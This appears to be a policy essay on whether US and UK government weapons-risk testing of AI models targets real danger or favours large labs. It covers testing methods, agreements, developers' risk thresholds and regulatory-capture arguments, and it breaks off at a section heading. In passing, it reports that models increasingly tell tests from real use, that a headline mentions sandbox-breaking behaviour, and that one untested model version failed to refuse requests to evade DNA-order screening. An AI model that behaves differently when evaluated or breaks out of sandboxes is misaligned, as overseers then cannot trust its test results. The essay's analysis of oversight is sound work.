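# Does Government Weapons Testing of AI Follow the Risk or Protect the Leading Labs?

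## Who tests AI models for weapons risk, and whose models they see first

Weapons testing of AI models evaluates whether a model could help someone make or use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Governments started this testing in 2023, after general-purpose models had begun to answer specialist questions in biology and chemistry. The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the Commerce Department. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Neither can require developers to hand over their models, so both rely on developers to share them voluntarily.

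OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the US government test their models under agreements it has announced. All five build, or are trying to build, frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Many other organisations also make capable models, including Meta, the French company Mistral and several Chinese firms. Some of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

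### What a weapons test consists of

The simplest test is a set of questions on subjects such as laboratory technique or the likely fault in a failed experiment. Evaluators compare the model's score with that of human specialists. The same questions are easy to reuse on every new model, which makes them the natural choice for comparing developers. However, they only test knowledge through written answers, and a model that scores well may still be a poor guide for a beginner working in a laboratory.

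Expert red-teaming comes closer to real use. Specialists in fields such as virology or chemical weapons spend hours or days with the model, posing as someone with a harmful aim, and judge whether its answers are correct and go beyond what an ordinary search would find. The method requires people who know the weapons field well enough to spot a plausible error, and few people do.

Studies of human performance are the most direct tests and the slowest. Researchers give one group of volunteers access to a model and another group only the internet, then set both the same task, such as writing a plan or carrying out a harmless procedure that stands in for a dangerous one. The uplift is how much better the group with the model performs. Such a study can take months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

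Any of these methods can serve as a capability test, which measures what a model can do, or as a safeguard test, which measures whether it refuses to do it. Safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring, stop a model from giving harmful help. An evaluator who gets a refusal learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about what the model knows. Testers therefore want versions of the model with the safeguards weakened or absent, which people with ordinary accounts never see. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, wrote in its 5 May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers "frequently provide" such versions.

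Some of the work also requires secret knowledge. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified from the moment someone creates it, so company staff without clearance can neither write realistic questions nor grade the answers. Even telling a developer that an answer is right could reveal a secret. Most of the relevant biology is openly published, but governments keep secret their assessments of who might attempt a biological attack and which difficulties have stopped such people before. Evaluators can use these assessments to judge which kinds of help from a model would matter.

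Whether testers need the developer's permission depends on when they test and how the model is released. Pre-deployment testing takes place before public release, while the model exists only on the developer's own systems, so it requires the developer's cooperation. Post-release testing examines a model that is already available. If the model is closed, meaning the public can use it only through the developer's service, testers can open an account like anyone else, but they get the public version, with its safeguards, on the developer's terms. If it is open-weight, they can download the full model without asking anyone. When a test finds a problem before release, the developer can still delay the model or strengthen its safeguards, but after an open-weight release nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

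### The testing bodies

The Biden administration set up CAISI within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute, following a 2023 executive order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". Its core work of evaluating frontier models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI has no permanent basis in law. Its first agreements with developers were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally required to act on its findings.

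The office has had an unsettled year. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to a letter to Lutnick from Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China (Khanna, 2026). The director of NIST then took over as acting head. By November the office had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though nearly all the documents about its testing use the older name. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who said the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted there fear political interference with findings, while others think the arrangement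 could bring the center more prominence and money.

UK AISI, which the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is considerably larger than CAISI. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while the Associated Press puts its funding at eight times CAISI's. The funding ratios differ largely because Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI this year, including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, while the Associated Press counts only the $10 million annual allocation. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Like CAISI, UK AISI has no regulatory powers, but it has close ties to the rest of government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

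Transformer considers UK AISI more productive than CAISI because recent model documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is a fair indication of visible output but a weak one of weapons testing, because the companies decide what their documents include, and anything CAISI found in a classified setting would be unlikely to appear there.

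Two other American bodies supply the weapons knowledge that a standards agency lacks. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several departments. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's evaluations, and that they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. The Energy Department does the nuclear work. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) looks after the American warhead stockpile, and its Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories designed the warheads. The NNSA has assessed Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risk since 2024, and the two built a filter to flag worrying nuclear conversations. Anthropic is a large developer, so the first models examined for nuclear risk also included those of a large developer.

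### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to agree to share their models with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published on 29 August 2024, announced a memorandum of understanding with each company. The institute would receive access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release". The companies promised this access, but no law required it. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

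NIST announced a second round of agreements on 5 May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In the same release, it said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy programme of July 2025. NIST did not name the earlier partners, but a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing" and that they "reflect updated MOUs".

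NIST did not say what had changed in the older agreements, but its two announcements suggest a shift in emphasis. In 2024 the stated purpose was to advance safe and trustworthy AI across "a range of risk areas". In 2026 NIST wrote of national security capabilities and of giving the government a clear view of international AI competition, and it called CAISI industry's primary point of contact within the US government for testing. The newer agreements also provide for testing in classified environments, which the 2024 announcement did not mention. Having companies voluntarily improve their products remained one of the aims.

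NIST's May 2026 release gives the only official count, saying that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on state-of-the-art models that developers had not yet released. These may not all have been pre-release tests, because the preceding sentence also mentions "post-deployment assessment and other research". NIST gave no breakdown by subject or developer, so it is unknown how many evaluations concerned biology or chemistry, or what share went to OpenAI and Anthropic, the only developers with announced agreements until that day.

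The Commerce Department removed its page about the new agreements within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link first showed an error message and later redirected to CAISI's own site. The department gave no reason. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* describes the deletion as a possible sign of disagreement inside the government, since several federal officials had publicly questioned early access because it could attract foreign cyber-espionage. The same article cautions that the deletion does not necessarily mean the agreements were cancelled, and later evidence supports this. NIST's website carries the full announcement, NIST also emailed it as a bulletin, and news agencies were still describing the agreements as current in late June.

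### Developers without an agreement

Meta was not taking part at the time of the second announcement, though it had launched a new model, Muse Spark, the month before. Tom's Hardware reported that day that every major American frontier lab now took part, which was true only if Meta was not counted as one. On 23 June 2026 Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* cited a New York Times report that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models, and that the administration was pressing it by email to submit them. Meta replied that it was working through the details and hoped "to sign the agreement soon". There appears to have been no announcement by early December 2026 that Meta had signed or that any other developer had joined.

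Meta has taken part in two related schemes, but neither is an agreement with CAISI on weapons testing. In August the White House invited Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss voluntary tests of hacking ability, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia also signed the White House accord of September 2026, whose members promised internal controls and outside auditors, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports.

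NIST's two announcements do not name Amazon, Nvidia, Mistral or any smaller firm. CAISI may still have examined those companies' models, because an informal arrangement would not appear in a press release, and the announcements cover only the American side. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluating AI when the government buys it, and a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation. So CAISI does sign agreements with small bodies, at least for research, but every developer with an announced agreement on early access is among the largest in the field or has investors who are.

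The government asked Meta for early testing, and Meta hesitated. Neither NIST nor the companies have published anything on whether smaller developers have asked for it and been refused.

### The limits of the public record

The fullest official accounts of weapons-related testing before release are now two years old. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published a report on each. Both reports covered biological capability, along with cyber capability and software development. Each identified the model, described the kinds of task used, and compared the model with earlier ones.

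The American side has published nothing similar on biology since. NIST's list of publications, which runs to mid-2026, gives each one a single line, and no biological or chemical result appears in the later lines. Those entries cover the statistics of evaluation, the monitoring of models in use, AI agents, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models CAISI could test after release without asking permission. UK AISI has published more. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 covers chemistry and biology, but it describes trends across the field rather than assessing each developer's model.

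The American record shrank further in June 2026. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Budd (2026) asked them to allow publication "to the extent possible", arguing that open results help other researchers and strengthen competition among developers. Transformer states that the administration stopped the assessment reports in June, and the Associated Press wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

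These accounts rely on some of the same reporting. Budd draws on a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June, which Khanna's August letter also cites, along with Transformer's article. The accounts also overstate the halt in publication. In July, NIST published on its website a joint assessment by CAISI and UK AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Khanna himself quotes it. However, this one known exception covers cyber capability and provides no information about biological or chemical risk.

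The newer federal arrangements are no easier to inspect. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for early government access to the most advanced models, with a classified process for measuring their cyber capability. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

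There is good reason to keep part of weapons testing secret, because a detailed account of where a model gives useful help would also benefit an attacker. That reason hardly applies to the text of the agreements, the number of biological tests per developer, or the criteria CAISI uses to choose its partners. NIST's two announcements summarise the agreements without reproducing them, and neither includes the criteria.

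Nobody disputes that testers get early access to the models of a few large developers, but people disagree about why. The risk explanation is that testing is concentrated on these developers because dangerous capabilities are too, and because there are too few qualified testers to cover everyone. The entrenchment explanation is that the arrangement works as an entry barrier, a cost or disadvantage that falls more heavily on new competitors than on established firms. It could have that effect even if no official or company intended it. One would expect the list of five names under either explanation.

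## The case that testing goes where the danger is

The view that testing follows the risk has supporters in the testing bodies, the AI companies and the biosecurity field, and among advocates of rules aimed at the few largest developers. They argue that new dangerous capabilities appear first in the most capable models, which only a few firms can afford to train. In their view, testers should begin with those firms because testers are scarce and a test before release can still change what the public receives.

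CAISI has never published a full defence of its choices, but its public statements fit this reasoning. Chris Fall, its director in May 2026, called independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI and its national security implications", in a statement quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. UK AISI staff help run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only risks that arise at the frontier. It cites the declaration by governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". The scope is also meant to complement other assessments, so its narrowness is not evidence that models behind the frontier are safe.

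### What developers have declared about their own models

The main public evidence that danger appears first at the frontier comes from developers. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with only a basic scientific background to make and use biological weapons. The safeguards included more than 100 security controls, by the company's count, and extra defences against users who try to get round the model's refusals. Steven Adler, who once led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, described Opus 4 as the first model to reach that level of risk. *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025) notes that developers' own testing teams had cleared the earlier leading models.

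Other leading developers reported similar concerns within months. In August 2025 Google DeepMind warned that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model was approaching the company's threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Failing to rule out a danger takes less evidence than demonstrating it, so these dates show when developers lost confidence that their models were harmless, which may be well before the models could meaningfully help a novice.

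OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical capability, High and the more severe Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate biological evaluations for each. Both models it released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, reached High, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Sol is the lighter model, and outside developers pay a quarter of Astra's price to use it. Capability at this level has therefore already spread from OpenAI's flagship to a cheaper everyday model, although both come from the same company.

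Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In November 2026 it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not reach CB-2. Part of the evidence came from teams who used the model on demanding research tasks, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and agrees with the verdict, but complains that outsiders can't tell what score would have crossed the threshold. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, he also doubts that OpenAI's new models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he is not confident of this.

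All these declarations come from the developer, which writes the threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it, and can move it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the company's threshold for novel weapons. The tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

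A developer will declare dangerous capabilities only if it looks for them, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ people to do so. If a smaller company's model reached the same level without such tests, the public record would not show it. In early 2025 Anthropic tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and called it the most concerning it had examined, because it had few guardrails, though it was not yet highly capable in this area. Adler points out that Anthropic had an incentive to say this about a competitor. The declarations are good evidence that leading models raised concern in 2025, but they do little to show that other models did not.

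Biology also has an exception to the rule that danger follows general capability. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra, who built up the federal government's capacity to evaluate models at NIST, distinguishes three risks: help with acquiring a biological weapon, help with getting around biosecurity controls, and the design of agents that do not exist in nature. The frontier argument fits the first two better than the third. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* explains that a relatively lightweight model trained on genetic or structural data can design new viruses that infect bacteria, as researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute did with their Evo models. Testers who looked only at the largest general-purpose models would miss such biological design tools.

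Frontier models may still matter here, because they can help build the specialised tools. SecureBio, a private organisation that tests models for biological risk, tested whether OpenAI's newest flagship could recreate published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. A version without safeguards scored 77.9% to 106.6%, in some cases exceeding the published results, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

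### Few developers, and a chance to act before release

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes special rules for any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. The proposal rests on the claim that few firms can reach the frontier. The paper estimates that five to ten American firms are there, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. It argues that a high spending threshold would spare start-ups and direct scarce regulatory attention where it is "needed most". Dean Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after co-writing the paper. The proposal concerns binding rules, whereas CAISI's tests are voluntary, but the reasoning about scarce attention applies to both.

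The two authors prefer a rule based on company size to the usual alternative, one based on the computing power used to train a model, because small models can be surprisingly capable. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was much smaller than its o1 model but outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. A rule based on OpenAI's spending would have covered o1-mini, which a rule based on training compute would almost certainly have missed. The two authors also reject a rule that applies only once a model shows dangerous capabilities, because it would give developers a reason not to look for them.

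Size is a poorer guide once other companies catch up. Four months after OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek roughly matched it with what Adler describes as a much smaller model. He still sees this as a reason to watch the leaders closely, because a new capability in one leading model is a "leading indicator" that many similar models will follow.

The argument also requires that tests before release make a difference, and SecureBio documents a case where one did. OpenAI gave it access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. Four days later SecureBio reported that one version, with the separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of test requests for help evading the checks on synthetic DNA orders. Earlier models had refused all of them with the filters off. On 6 November OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, and it released the model on 17 November.

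The test led to the repair of a second line of defence. The versions with full safeguards had already blocked every such request, so the repair matters mainly when someone gets past the filters or has permission to work without them. Because SecureBio is a private tester, the case shows what early access can achieve rather than what governments have achieved with it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that UK AISI also had early access that autumn, to the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic released that model in two forms. The widely available one, Fable, blocks most biology research requests, while organisations that pass a verification process can apply for the more permissive Mythos. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can respond to a test by changing who gets which version.

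Developers can also ignore the results. Adler observes that a company that delays a release for more careful testing risks losing ground to a less cautious competitor. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, wants independent evaluators to probe models before release so the public doesn't have to rely on voluntary company disclosures. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, also wants governments to agree in advance on how to respond to each warning sign. He accepts Bill Gates's view that AI crossed a threshold in biology this year, but says this prompted no response because nobody had decided what the response should be.

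The shortage of testers limits expert work far more than it limits the use of question sets. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI, developed 600 chemistry questions with CAISI and ran them on roughly 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The shortage can therefore justify giving only a few developers full testing, but it is a poor reason not to test the others at all.

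### An invented example of how to share out the tests

Suppose testers can run ten full tests a year and have forty new models to choose from. These numbers are invented. The value of a test is the chance that it finds a new danger multiplied by the chance that the finding changes something.

| Models and time of test | Number of models | Chance of finding a new danger | Chance that the finding changes something | Value per test |
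|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier models, before release | 12 | 20% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Open-weight models behind the frontier, after release | 8 | 10% | 10% | 0.01 |
| Smaller closed models, before release | 20 | 2% | 50% | 0.01 |

Ten tests of frontier models produce one useful finding a year on average. If the testers instead cover a quarter of each group, they test three frontier models, two open-weight models and five smaller ones, and average 0.37 useful findings a year. Concentrating on the frontier is almost three times as productive, and it remains the best plan as long as the tenth frontier test is worth more than the first test of anything else.

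That condition can fail when frontier developers release frequent minor updates. If six of the twelve frontier models were updates with a 2% chance of containing a new danger, testing one of them would be worth 0.01, no more than testing a model from the other groups. Four of the ten tests could then go elsewhere at no loss. GPT-6.2 Astra was such an update. SecureBio found mixed changes in its biological capabilities and no clear jump. But SecureBio also found the missing refusals in the same assessment, so even a modest update can be worth a safeguard test.

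Open-weight models score poorly in the table because a finding made after release is useful for little except warning others. If their developers allowed tests before release, the chance that a finding changes something might rise to 50%, the same as for the closed models. Each test would then be worth 0.05, still only half the value of a frontier test.

So far, the calculation treats every change as equally valuable. But if testers miss a danger in a closed model, the developer can still add filters or ban users later. Suppose these later repairs would prevent three-quarters of the harm. Testing before release then prevents only the remaining quarter, and the value of a frontier test falls from 0.10 to 0.025. Developers can't make these repairs to an open-weight model after release, so testing it beforehand keeps its full value of 0.05. The best plan is now to test all eight open-weight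 models and two frontier models, for a total value of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for testing ten frontier models.

With these numbers, open-weight models take priority for testing if testers see them before release and later repairs would prevent more than half the harm from a closed model. Testing an open-weight model after release is still worth only 0.01, so the frontier models keep their priority.

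### Open-weight models and the limits of the argument

Someone who accepts the whole risk argument could therefore still want to test open-weight models first. Adler says a DeepSeek model with dangerous biological capabilities would be especially worrying because anyone could download it, nobody could enforce safeguards on it, and its developer would be outside American jurisdiction. With a closed model, the developer can at least watch for misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. It could not have blocked them if they had been running a downloaded model on their own computers.

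In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht says the US administration allowed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 after the company demonstrated filters that block dangerous requests. He adds that this approach cannot work for open-weight models because users can remove the filters. Leicht also writes that the worst risks now seem to emerge at Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI because they have access to the most capable models, but he calls this concentration "a transient artefact". If he is right, the case for testing frontier models first weakens as other developers catch up.

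Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of this. They accept that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, and that rules based on developer size might then be inadequate. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" to how to govern those models. They suggest separate rules for the firms behind the frontier, if there are few enough of them, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They believe restrictions on possessing powerful models would seriously threaten personal liberty. They still think the leading developers would need special oversight, because the most advanced systems would continue to pose risks of their own.

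Defenders of the present priorities have two replies. The first is that testers cannot make a Chinese company share its model before release, so they often cannot run the most valuable tests of open-weight models. This is true of DeepSeek, but it does not explain why testers would pass over a willing American or European developer. The second is that testing frontier models also gives early warning of what open-weight models may be able to do months later. How useful that warning is depends on how far open-weight models lag behind and whether anyone uses the time to prepare.

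Preparation could also make tests after release more valuable. Panjabi stresses that an attacker still needs synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and he wants the companies that supply them to do more screening. A dangerous finding in a released open-weight model could prompt them to do so. If plans agreed in advance tripled the chance that the finding changes something, from 10% to 30%, testing such a model in the invented example would be worth 0.03, slightly more than the 0.025 for a closed frontier model.

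## The case that concentrated testing protects established labs

The rival explanation for which developers get tested is commercial advantage. Investors, free-market think tanks and supporters of open-weight models have made most of this argument, usually about AI safety laws. Some have extended the criticism to the government's early access to models, but there they mostly object to licensing or to a secret cybersecurity framework. No prominent critic appears to have accused CAISI or UK AISI of choosing whom to test for biological, chemical or nuclear risk in order to protect a developer.

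### What critics have said about AI rules

In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that big technology companies would profit if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors protected from new startup and open source competition", as Fudzilla (2023) reported. The same year, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Futurism. Regulatory capture means that an industry controls or greatly influences the rules that govern it. LeCun repeated the accusation after Anthropic reported a large cyberattack carried out by AI. According to The Decoder, he thought such companies were using questionable studies to win rules that would shut out open models.

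David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and then remained an adviser to President Trump, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was talking about state legislation, for which he held the company "principally responsible" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Amodei published a rebuttal, and the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm has invested in Anthropic (Fortune, 2025), called the company "one of the good guys". The accusers have interests too. Andreessen invests in AI companies, and LeCun worked for a company that gave away open-weight models. These interests do not make anyone on either side wrong.

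*AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), a paper in *AI & Society*, makes the case more cautiously. It argues that AI safety rules have enormous potential for capture but concedes that very few authors have described the problem in detail.

### What they have said about government testing

Sacks came closest in August 2026, when he attacked a plan that Hassabis had published the month before. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that the reviews would start as voluntary and could become binding. Sacks called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that it would become "pure regulatory capture", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's partisan article *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).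 Sacks was describing a body that would approve models, which CAISI does not do.

In September Sacks told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending that they needed outside evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he also disputes the independence of METR, a private testing organisation. Sacks worries that testers will reach smaller developers, whereas the entrenchment explanation, as applied to CAISI, is that testers harm smaller developers by passing them over. Both can be right, but only if the harm depends on the kind of test. A newcomer might suffer from having to pay for a compulsory test, and also from being unable to get a useful voluntary one.

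The clearest claim about government testing itself came from more than two dozen organisations, ranging from the free-market R Street Institute to the consumer group Public Citizen. They wrote to Trump on 9 September 2026 about the White House's unpublished framework for early access to models. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) warns that a framework shared only with the largest companies may "entrench the use of models created by the largest AI labs". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. The signatories wanted the framework published and did not object to testing itself. Their complaint applies to weapons testing only by analogy, because the June order behind the framework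 provides for measuring cyber capability.

*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, discusses CAISI's May 2026 agreements, which cover biosecurity and chemical weapons. It warns that requiring government tests before release could help American developers "thwart open-source competitors through regulatory capture". That warning is about compulsory tests, but the agreements are voluntary.

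### The economics behind the charge

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit. The state can do things for a firm that it cannot do itself, such as forbid others to enter its market. A few large companies each gain a lot from such a rule, so they have reason to organise and lobby for it. The losers are scattered, and some have not founded their companies yet. In Stigler's account, the benefit comes from the state's power to compel, which CAISI lacks.

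Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a firm might welcome a rule that costs it money. If the rule raises competitors' costs, the market price may go up. The firm gains when the price rises by more than its own average cost does, even if its competitors stay in business.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law makes every developer spend $5 million a year on testing. An established lab with 100 million subscriptions pays 5 cents per subscription, while a newcomer with 500,000 pays $10. The newcomer has to charge more. If that lets the established lab raise its annual price by 10 cents without losing customers, it earns an extra $10 million a year, twice what it spends on testing.

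Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how such rules win political support. Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because legal shops had to close for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act. The two groups didn't have to deceive each other or even speak to each other.

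Andreessen borrowed the phrase for a section title in his essay (Andreessen, 2023). An R Street Institute article applies the comparison to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and leading AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere and that companies may share their concerns. It gives two reasons why AI fits the pattern. First, officials depend on developers to explain complicated models, so developers can influence how the rules define them. Second, competition is fierce, which gives the leading companies a reason to seek protection.

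Sacks's own description of the market fits poorly with the second reason. He says that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and claim their lead is widening. If that is right, newcomers threaten them less, so they have less to gain from a barrier.

A coalition of the kind Yandle described, with advocates and businesses on the same side, has formed around American testing. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the trade association Information Technology Industry Council led a letter that cites the goals of the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. Advocacy groups, universities and Amazon signed it. But the same organizations would have signed if they all thought the institute was useful, so the mix of names is weak evidence that any of them wanted protection. Amazon also has no announced testing agreement.

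### Four routes from testing to advantage

An official test can reassure buyers. The Washington Examiner describes CAISI's agreements as giving "some confidence" that someone independent has checked the companies' safety claims. In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (2024), Claudia Wilson, then an analyst at the Center for AI Policy, expected testing to make Americans more willing to use AI, but she was writing about the industry as a whole. The tested firms would gain at the expense of others only if buyers know whom the government has tested and care about it when they choose. Other developers must also have no access to the same test or to equally convincing assurance from a private tester.

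American buyers currently have little information to judge by. They can find out that xAI has an agreement with CAISI, but CAISI has published no biological or chemical results for xAI's models. Such an agreement is poor evidence of safety because it shows only that a company took part. It is still convenient for the company, which keeps it even if its models score badly.

Testers also tell developers what is wrong with their models. A company that fixes the vulnerabilities UK AISI finds improves its product without hiring the specialists itself. This holds competitors back only if the advice matters to customers or regulators and competitors can't buy it or read it in published work. Competitors can buy some advice on biology, because private organisations such as SecureBio also test models. Nuclear advice, such as the NNSA's help with Anthropic's filter, is much harder to replace. But few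 customers choose a chatbot for its nuclear filter, so the commercial value is probably small unless a regulator or government buyer asks for one.

Established labs could also gain a subtler advantage from the way testers set their thresholds. Testers learn what to measure, and which scores should worry them, from the models they have. If those models all run on their developers' servers, testers may come to expect answer filters, account monitoring and the ability to withdraw access. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Amodei has argued that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because their developers give up such controls on release. He is right that they give up these controls, but a standard that required them would favour companies like his even where an open-weight developer had reduced the danger in another way, such as leaving hazardous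 material out of the training data.

The White House's cybersecurity framework shows how concentrated testing could protect established labs. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials were expected to model it on evaluations already under way. Days later, the White House was reportedly preparing to bring powerful open-weight models into the framework, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File* (2026). Open-weight developers may therefore face tests that officials designed for other companies' models. But Semafor also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the August briefing, which counts against the idea that the leading labs wrote the framework. A testing threshold would also exclude developers only if missing it carried a consequence.

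Finally, a voluntary test may become compulsory. Established labs would then have staff who know the tests and are known to officials, while newcomers would face the fixed costs for the first time. Sacks reportedly raised this fear in a call to Trump on the morning of a planned signing ceremony for an order on reviewing frontier models. Lawfare says the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. The order Trump signed in June expressly forbids mandatory licensing, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

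Several critics think the testing is already compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. SmarterX reports that Dean Ball, by then a former White House adviser, reached a similar conclusion in June, shortly before he was due to join OpenAI. The James Madison Institute points to China, where regulators turned a light registration rule into a licensing system by withholding approval.

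Mandatory testing favours established labs only if it also covers their smaller competitors. A rule with the high spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed would exempt start-ups and burden the leading labs. Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, according to a Reuters report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Such a law's effect on competition would depend heavily on which developers it covered.

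### Exclusion by design and exclusion by accident

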